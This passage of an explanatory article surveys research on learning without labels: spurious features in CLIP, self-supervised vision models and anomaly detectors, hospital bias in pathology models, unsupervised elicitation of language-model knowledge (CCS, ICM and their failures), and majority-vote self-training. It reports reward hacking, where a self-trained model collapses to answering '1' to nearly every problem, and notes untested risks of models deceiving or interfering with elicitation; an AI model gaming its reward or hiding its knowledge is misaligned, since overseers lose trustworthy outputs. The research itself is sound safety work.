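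How the detector adds up differences also matters. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10, while noise changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each. Adding the differences gives the defect a total of 10 and the noise 50, but squaring them first gives the defect 100 and the noise 25. In line with this, a version that did not square the differences fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74. But raising the differences to the fourth power did not solve the problem, and PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

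### Why text and people stand out

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws mainly to the models and training methods, and less to the data. Training methods make some features more salient than others, so they are one source of the biases that matter in the theorem about hidden factors.

Cropping is the important step in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. If a photograph shows a man holding a salmon, two random crops will probably both contain part of the man, since he is large and near the centre. A model can rely on his jacket to give the crops similar numbers and set them apart from crops of other photographs. Once that works, the model gains little from learning what the fish looks like. This resembles blocking in the learning of speech sounds.

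CLIP has to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture often helps. The caption of a photograph of a shop sign probably mentions the shop's name. Faces can help in the same way, and BiLRP showed that CLIP responded especially to faces in the fish pictures.

This explanation fits the different errors the models made. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so comparing it with the others can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. A more convincing test would be to train the same model on the same pictures with different kinds of cropping, and see whether people became less prominent.

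The evidence is stronger for anomaly detectors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues found that different types of detector went wrong in different ways on the same products. One type, which in effect compared each picture with the average training picture, scored 94.7 out of 100 at detecting damaged wood but only about 32 for basing its decisions on the damaged areas. It mostly responded to the stripes in the wood. The team got better results by combining several detectors, because they had different weaknesses.

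### How one flaw spreads

Companies and researchers build many systems on the same foundation model, and each system can inherit that model's flaws. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such models "a single point of failure" in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. PubMedCLIP, for example, inherited CLIP's tendency to read text in images.

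The mathematics of the X-ray classifier shows how this happens. It scores a new picture x by comparing it with the training pictures xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

Here k is the similarity that the foundation model assigns to two pictures. The labels determine the weights αᵢ and the constant θ, but they do not change k. If k mostly reflects printed text, so will any classifier that uses it, unless the labelled examples lead to weights that cancel out the effect of the text.

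Labels can therefore help a classifier rely less on a feature that is too prominent, if the examples show that it is misleading, but they can't restore a feature that the foundation model has discarded. If the foundation model gives two species of fish the same numbers, no classifier built on those numbers can tell them apart. Developers would have to retrain the foundation model or use another one.

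### Do labels or captions make the difference?

CLIP is not really unsupervised, which is one objection to using these results as evidence about missing feedback. People wrote the captions it learned from, and these are implicit supervision because they often name what is in a picture. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) say in *Dyslexify* that CLIP's "reliance on textual supervision" makes it vulnerable to misleading text. The clearest result, CLIP's response to the logos, therefore comes from a model that had some information about what pictures show. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the simple defect detector are better tests of learning without feedback, but the evidence from the fish is less clear.

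Another objection is that supervised models take shortcuts too, as the horse classifier did. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment in which covering the lungs did not affect the accuracy of some supervised COVID-19 classifiers. Labels can't rule out a shortcut that fits all of them, as with the four cards.

The supervised network resisted the logo and made fewer errors associated with people. However, it had learned from labels for the same kinds of truck and fish that appeared in the test, so its training had already favoured the relevant features. A fairer comparison would use a network trained with labels for a different task, such as recognising furniture. If that network also confused people with fish, this would suggest that labels help only when they concern the task being tested. The existing comparison supports the claim that labels help with the task they were made for,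 but it does not show that supervised models are generally more reliable.

### Removing the unwanted feature

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five raised its accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, without reducing its accuracy on the original pictures. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of those parts were also useful for recognising trucks.

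For the defect detectors, the researchers blurred every picture before training and testing. With blurring, the F1 score after the change in resizing rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for the simple detector and from 0.85 to 0.96 for PatchCore. The researchers did not report a fix for the X-rays or the fish.

Both repairs required someone to decide what was irrelevant. A model that can't read text is a poor choice for recognising road signs, and blurring could hide hairline cracks. The repairs gave the models information about the task that training had not provided.

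Later work has made it easier to remove CLIP's response to text. Hufe and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, cause most of this response. One of them also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary pictures, the kind of cue that misled the horse classifier. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 percentage points on one test, and lowered accuracy on the same pictures without the text by less than one point. The method also protected a skin-cancer model after misleading text had reduced its accuracy by up to 22%. But it removes the response only from CLIP's summary of the whole image, and many systems also use CLIP's information about separate parts, which can still be affected by the text.

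*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such heads without labelled pictures, partly by looking for features that respond to pictures with little in common except text. Suppressing these heads raised the average accuracy of five versions of CLIP from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of pictures of objects with misleading text, but lowered it from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary pictures. Another version, which suppresses a head only when it is unusually active, reached 76.8% on the misleading pictures and lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary ones.

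### Hospitals in tissue samples

Removing an unwanted feature is harder when it affects the whole picture. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so each hospital's slides have a recognisable appearance. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 foundation models for analysing tissue and found that all of them were vulnerable to these differences. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' numerical representations of the slides with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a malignant sample as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

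Models that had learned from both images and text reports were among the best, even though captions had encouraged CLIP to read text in pictures. A pathologist's report describes the tissue and seldom helps a model identify the scanner. The effect of training on text may depend on whether the text directs the model towards the features the later task needs.

Information about which hospital a slide came from does no harm unless a classifier uses it to make a diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using six foundation models and four sets of slides, each from two hospitals. They varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides from zero to the maximum possible, but kept the two uncorrelated in the test slides. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation in training increased.

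The two models that had learned from images and text held up well on breast cancer, but one of them did poorly on slides of lymph nodes with one way of combining the image patches. It averaged 55% across the different levels of connection, barely better than guessing, while the other averaged 79%.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes differences between hospitals from the models' numbers. It made results worse in 34 of 48 comparisons and better in 14. They suggest that the correction may also remove information needed for diagnosis. This is hard to avoid when one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides and the other supplies most of the healthy ones, because the difference between the hospitals looks much like the difference between the diagnoses.

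## Finding what a language model takes to be true, without labels

Pathologists can check a foundation model's diagnoses against their own. But people also want language models to answer questions whose answers no expert can check, and human labels for such questions would be unreliable. For example, a model that learns from people's ratings can learn false answers that the raters didn't recognise as false.

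*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding what a language model takes to be true without using labels. Information about what is true helps to predict text, so a model may represent truth internally even when it writes something false. If researchers could find that representation, they could read answers directly from it. Researchers now call this kind of approach unsupervised elicitation. It faces the same identifiability problem as the search for hidden factors in images.

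### Contrast-consistent search

The method that Burns and colleagues introduced, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
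3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true.
5. Answer "yes" if the probe rates the "Yes" statement as more probable than the "No" statement.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because the two statements differ most obviously in their last word. Suppose one activation gains 10 if a statement ends in "Yes", gains 1 if it is true and loses 1 if it is false. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 11 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", while "Are cats reptiles?" gives 9 and 1. The averages are 10 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Subtracting each average from the values for that answer leaves 1 and −1 for the first question, and −1 and 1 for the second, so the sign shows which statements are true.

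If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability p⁺ and the "No" statement a probability p⁻, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. Some possible values show why it needs both terms:

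| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, and one that always answered 0 would be perfectly confident, but neither would be useful. The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, which uses a little information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, using statements joined by "and".

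"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across the five models that hadn't already trained on most of these datasets. Asking the same models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that were answered incorrectly. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. However, the model behaved similarly when the answers at the start were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test any models that deceive on purpose.

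Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, did almost as well, with 70.1% accuracy. It picks the direction in which the differences between the activations in each pair vary most, without using any rule about negation. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that truth is a salient feature inside language models. If they are right, the method could fail wherever another feature is more salient.

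### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions of Burns and colleagues, who had expected few features besides truth to do so. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse for an odd number. This probe would have zero loss because it would be perfectly consistent and confident.

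A second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss. Each question contributes to the loss separately, so swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for any one question leaves the total unchanged. With three questions, eight sets of answers have the same loss. The theorems don't show that a simple probe can represent all of these alternatives, or that training would find them. That depends on the learner's biases, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

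The first experiment in "Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" used film reviews as prompts for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Half the prompts, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". The unsupervised methods' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA, a clustering method and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

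Real data rarely contain anything that odd, so the next experiment added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained on the right answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. We would expect this if the methods failed because the task signal was missing.

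It is less clear that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each prompt ended with the model's supposed answer, "positive" or "negative", and the probes might just have detected whether that word matched the one attributed to Alice. A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving her opinion unstated. In its examples, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that her dislike of capitalism led her to mislabel texts about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while PCA and clustering mostly gave the right one.

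The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did better if the prompt included an instruction to interpret the questions literally. A developer without labels would have no principled way to choose the better prompt.

Burns suggested in a separate essay that only a few features would look like truth, so people could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet is easier with information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent.

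*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a partial remedy. The method sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which removes the differences between them. In a later test with a different distracting opinion, it did not appreciably improve on the original normalisation.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for more structure than negation provides. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It starts with a pretrained model that has had no human feedback, and produces pseudo-labels for training it. The score of a set of labels is

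U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms.

One of the paper's examples has four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

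Suppose that with the labels false, true, false, true, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The sum of the natural logarithms is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the last two labels were swapped, the labels would no longer fit a single idea of harmlessness. The model might then give each one a probability of 0.3, and the sum would be about −4.8.

Labelling every claim "true" could score even better on predictability, because the pattern is so simple. But it would contradict itself, since two opposite claims can't both be true. The search therefore works as follows:

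1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and decreases as the search goes on.

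The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the results, which means that they continued the models' training on these labels. They compared this with fine-tuning on labels from outside:

| Task | Labels from outside | ICM | CCS |
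|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

The outside labels were the correct answers except for the replies, where they came from one human annotator per example. On that task, the model did better with its own labels, judged by the majority vote of four people. The potential advantage is clearer on the blog task, where five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so training a model to imitate them would have wasted much of its ability.

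The researchers also used ICM on 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model, which is a model that scores replies. They then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, used in Anthropic's production systems, so the result depends on how that model rates replies.

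ICM is also limited to concepts that the model already associates with the wording of the task, so it cannot elicit a designer's private one. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. They decided that the poem with the sun was always better, then asked Llama to judge which poem was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than chance. A better search could not have helped, because nothing in the task connected quality with the sun, but a few labels would have supplied the missing information.

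### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the apparent supervision to the model's earlier training. The model learns from text which answers tend to go together, and ICM uses this to choose among possible sets of labels. In a slightly simplified version of their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody else uses it on either. Of all people, 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on chips, but only 17.5% do both. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most probable combination, although mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food.

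Searching for coherent answers can therefore find a good set that answering each question separately would miss. This works well if the model's expectations match the pattern behind the right answers. But a mistaken ideology is also a coherent set of answers. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the learner also has some correct labels, so it does not guarantee that coherence alone leads to the truth.

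The tests in Wen and colleagues' paper may also have been easier than they looked. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that methods that use much less compute came close to ICM's results. When the model judged replies after seeing one example with a random label, its accuracy was within one percentage point of what it achieved after seeing several correctly labelled examples. The example presumably showed the model what kind of answer to give, since it contained no reliable information about which replies were good.

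The benchmark of misconceptions may also have leaked information. ICM's consistency rule specified which answers to a question had the same truth value, so if one answer was obviously false, the algorithm could label others correctly without being able to judge them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. Someone without labels would not know when to stop the search. They found that using all the available training examples improved fine-tuning on correct labels by about ten points, but improved the simple unsupervised methods less or not at all. A method that matches labelled training on a small dataset can therefore still fall short of what labelled training achieves with more data.

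### A professor's opinion

All of these tests also had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, no known feature more salient than truth, and a right answer to every question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time, using pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

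They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting a model. In place of ICM they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and feeds a model's answers back to it as examples for the next round. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on easy questions with known answers in the hope that it will work on hard ones. The easy questions asked which of two numbers was larger. For comparison, other probes and prompts used the right answers to the hard questions.

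In the first experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, they gave one solution extra punctuation or rewrote it in another tense. None of these changes was related to which solution was correct.

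| What the researchers added | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| A different tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the damage, so they would need a separate measure of salience to test the explanation. Language models' answers also often follow opinions in their prompts, and authority is a reasonable guide to truth in much of their training text.

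The next experiment used short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The methods' answers matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This was intended when the prompt was about whether the statement was left-wing, but it also happened when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The only exception among the methods without labels for the task was a group of ensembles that combined many probes found by PCA.

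This looks like unwanted generalisation, but political leaning is also easier to recognise than accuracy, and a small model may not know enough to check the claims. A test with online comments does not depend on obscure facts. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

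### Rare failures and questions of value

People who want to detect dangerous behaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. This could be a problem for CCS. In the example with cats, if the right answer to every training question is "yes", the activation is always 11 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". These are also the averages, so subtracting them leaves zero everywhere, and the probe can't learn anything about truth. The same would happen if every right answer were "no".

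Canavan and colleagues tested this by training probes on only correct or only incorrect maths solutions. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected from the example. With only incorrect solutions, they surprisingly did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Perhaps some errors are easier for the model to detect than others, which would leave differences for a probe to find, but this would need testing. An unbalanced training set is not always harmful, but a developer without labels would not know which case applied.

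In a more realistic test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. A method's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalisation, which did not use these sequences, scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

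*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that performance was already low with balanced training, partly because of distracting features such as length. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could exploit this difference without recognising malicious commands.

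The last problem is that some questions have no factual answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. An ideal method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements scores in between. The measure of relative confidence was

½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of question count equally. If the maths scores are all 3 or −3, half of each, and the political scores are all 1 or −1, the result is 4.5/5, or 90%. If the political scores are also 3 or −3, it is 50%.

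No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some ranked the maths solutions well. CCS partly learned to separate maths from politics, which was easy because the two datasets looked so different. Bootstrapping marked every politically liberal answer as correct, and so treated a set of values as facts. This might be expected of a method that searches for answers that belong together.

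### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If the most salient feature isn't truth, a less salient one might be. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or directions found by PCA. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples, to keep the probes from cancelling out. This helps if many of the probes contain some information about truth, but if most of them follow political leaning, their agreement would reinforce the mistake.

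Another version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. The researchers also trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. These methods sometimes helped, but none solved the problem reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political distraction, for example, but not the confusion between explicit and toxic comments.

Labels on easy questions can rule out features that don't track truth on those questions. But everyone agrees which of two numbers is larger, for example, so labels on such questions fit both "true" and "what people believe". Those two features differ on the hard questions that people get wrong. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that even a probe trained with labels can't distinguish truth from the expected answer if the two always coincide in training, but that examples where they differ can separate them.

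Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, adds in the comments on Shrivastava and colleagues' post that training on easy examples works less well when the hard ones are very different. The results with commands suggest that a more capable model may be less affected by such a difference, but they come from one comparison between two models.

### Failures without a warning

Unsupervised elicitation is most useful when nobody has the right answers, but its accuracy can't be measured in those cases. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method could sort the systems' actions by length or political tone, rather than by whether they were legal, and still produce confident scores, so good results on school maths would falsely reassure its users.

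Even the experiments relied on labels that such users would lack. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers used the right answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". They also chose the part of the network where CCS worked best on the original maths problems.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the language model, including the version of ICM that produced Wen and colleagues' best results. They also did not test models that might deliberately interfere with the search. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and ICM came closer to the results obtained with correct labels when the models were larger, so the failures may not be the same size in stronger models. A stronger model might represent truth more clearly, but also other people's beliefs.

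The researchers recommend testing new methods on data with known distractions before using them where nobody can check the answers. Such tests can expose a method that follows a professor's opinion, but they can't cover a distraction nobody thought to include. Wen and colleagues would also have people specify the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

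## Language models that reward their own majority answer

Internal coherence maximisation labels the examples before the model trains on them. In majority-vote self-training, the model keeps making new labels as it learns, so its mistakes at one step can affect the labels at the next.

Suppose a language model has to learn from maths problems whose answers nobody has supplied. Training repeats four steps:

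1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the commonest one.
3. Each solution that ends in this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more probable.

The most common answer among the model's solutions serves as a pseudo-label. Researchers call it the majority answer, even when far fewer than half of the solutions give it. The method assumes that answers are more likely to be right if they agree. This is often reasonable, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to differ. But the reward gives no feedback from the task, so the model resembles people who practise alone and reinforce their own guesses.

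Having the model write more solutions makes the vote more consistent but can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among five solutions is then right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those votes are instead wrong 68% and 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable, so developers generally can't detect it without outside information.

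### How a small lead grows

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues worked out what this reward does to the answers to a single problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally means rewards for answers that someone can check.) They start from a common training objective:

average reward − β × (distance from a reference model)

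The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. The distribution that maximises this objective gives each solution y the probability

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for solutions with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore multiplies the first group by e^(1/β) and the second by 1, then divides both by Z. Z cancels when we compare the groups, which gives the sharpening rule:

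new odds of the majority answer = e^(1/β) × old odds

Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, and the right answer starts with 0.35. The odds of the wrong answer are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and each full update multiplies them by 2.72:

| Full updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
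| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer started out nearly as probable as the wrong one, but after three updates the model hardly ever gives it. If their starting probabilities had been swapped, the probability of the right answer would have risen to 0.93 just as quickly.

In practice, each training step moves only part of the way to the optimum. If a step covers a tenth of the distance, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.40 to about 0.42. He and colleagues proved that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every step covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance.

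The proof also uses the current model as the reference for each update, as the table does. If the reference were fixed at the original model, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. He and colleagues used no distance penalty in their default runs, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of their training than to its speed.

They checked the assumptions by training a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. On four problems, the most common answer started with 7–15% of the votes, never lost its lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. Votes among eight solutions are less stable. In the example above, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one in more than a third of such votes.

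### Early gains and collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting did at least as well as training on the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Under the sharpening rule, this can happen if the right answer is already the model's most common one on most problems, because the model then only needs to give it more consistently. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues suggests that some of the early gain may also come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

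As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports such a collapse in the same model, which ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. The average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. This is a clear case of unwanted generalisation, because the model got almost the maximum reward by following a simple rule that had nothing to do with solving the problems.

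He et al. tried to prevent collapse by tuning four settings, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. With 32 solutions per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, but with eight it did not collapse during the run. More solutions make the vote steadier, so the sharpening happens faster, whether or not the vote is right. A small penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

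Results also varied by model. A Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions still had more than 80% of its rewards right at the end of a run, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. He and colleagues found that models which take longer to collapse tend to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. They recommend using the number of steps before collapse to test a model's potential without true answers. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give, so measuring it requires the true answers.

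Majority voting is one of five self-made rewards that they compared. The other four reward confidence directly, and some of them fail in quite different ways:

| Reward | What raises it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the commonest answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Strongly preferring some next words over others | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Solutions became too short |
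| Trajectory-level entropy | Words that are probable on average | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Repetition |

The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word solution has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-word solution about 0.00003, so a reward based on this probability favours short solutions. The entropy rewards use averages, which removes the advantage of short solutions. But repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can raise its average by repeating itself.

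In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's most probable answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its correctness didn't change, and the model mostly became more confident in the answer it already had.

### Wrong votes that help with other problems

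Training a model on its own majority answers can raise its accuracy above that of the original model's votes. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 30 competition problems without their answers. The original model's majority vote among 1,024 solutions was right 50.8% of the time, while the trained model's individual solutions were right 68.1% of the time. Training must therefore have changed some majority answers from wrong to right, contrary to the theorem's assumption, rather than only strengthening the initial ones. He and colleagues note concerns that such models may have already seen benchmark problems, which might have made the right answers easier to bring out.

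Training a model on wrong answers can still improve it. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems. They also trained it on each of six problems separately, where the most rewarded solution was mostly wrong. In each case, it learned to answer the same two other problems correctly. But those two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them alone, so almost any training that made the model more decisive might have been enough to correct them.

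Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if many other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

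Suppose each of 100 problems pushes the model one unit towards better reasoning, and 40 wrong votes each add a push of five units. If the wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a combined push of about 5 × √40, or 32 units, compared with 100 units towards better reasoning. If they all push the same way, their combined push is 200 units. A larger batch makes unrelated errors less important, because their combined push grows only with the square root of their number.

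Wilson and colleagues measured the updates that wrong majority answers produced in five models and found them about as unrelated to one another as updates from random rewards. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them. The researchers also started with rewards based on the true answers and reversed up to 30% of them at random, which didn't change the direction of the update. Reversing the same proportion using one rule for every problem, based on solution length, badly distorted it.

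This makes the early gains less surprising. But training on true answers still gave better final results, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when answers share the same mistake, as with common misconceptions. They measured the updates at individual points in training, including steps 10 and 20, which doesn't rule out that a slight shared bias could build up over a longer run.

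### Why more problems make things worse

Training on more problems can cause collapse when a model learns from majority voting, although more data usually helps. He et al. trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with sets of 128 or fewer and collapsed with sets of 512 or more. They argue that the model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. Consistent with this, it moved about half as far from its original behaviour with 32 problems as with 512.

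This helps explain why test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the problems it has to answer, has had good results. When a model was trained and tested on the same 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also improved on problems from a different competition.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), Ding explains why the number of problems matters, using a model with two possible answers to every problem. A learner's preference for "yes" on problem i is

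zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that problem and v affects all of them. In a language model, v could be a tendency to give short answers or a particular number. The coupling strength λ determines how much v changes each answer. A preference of zero means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

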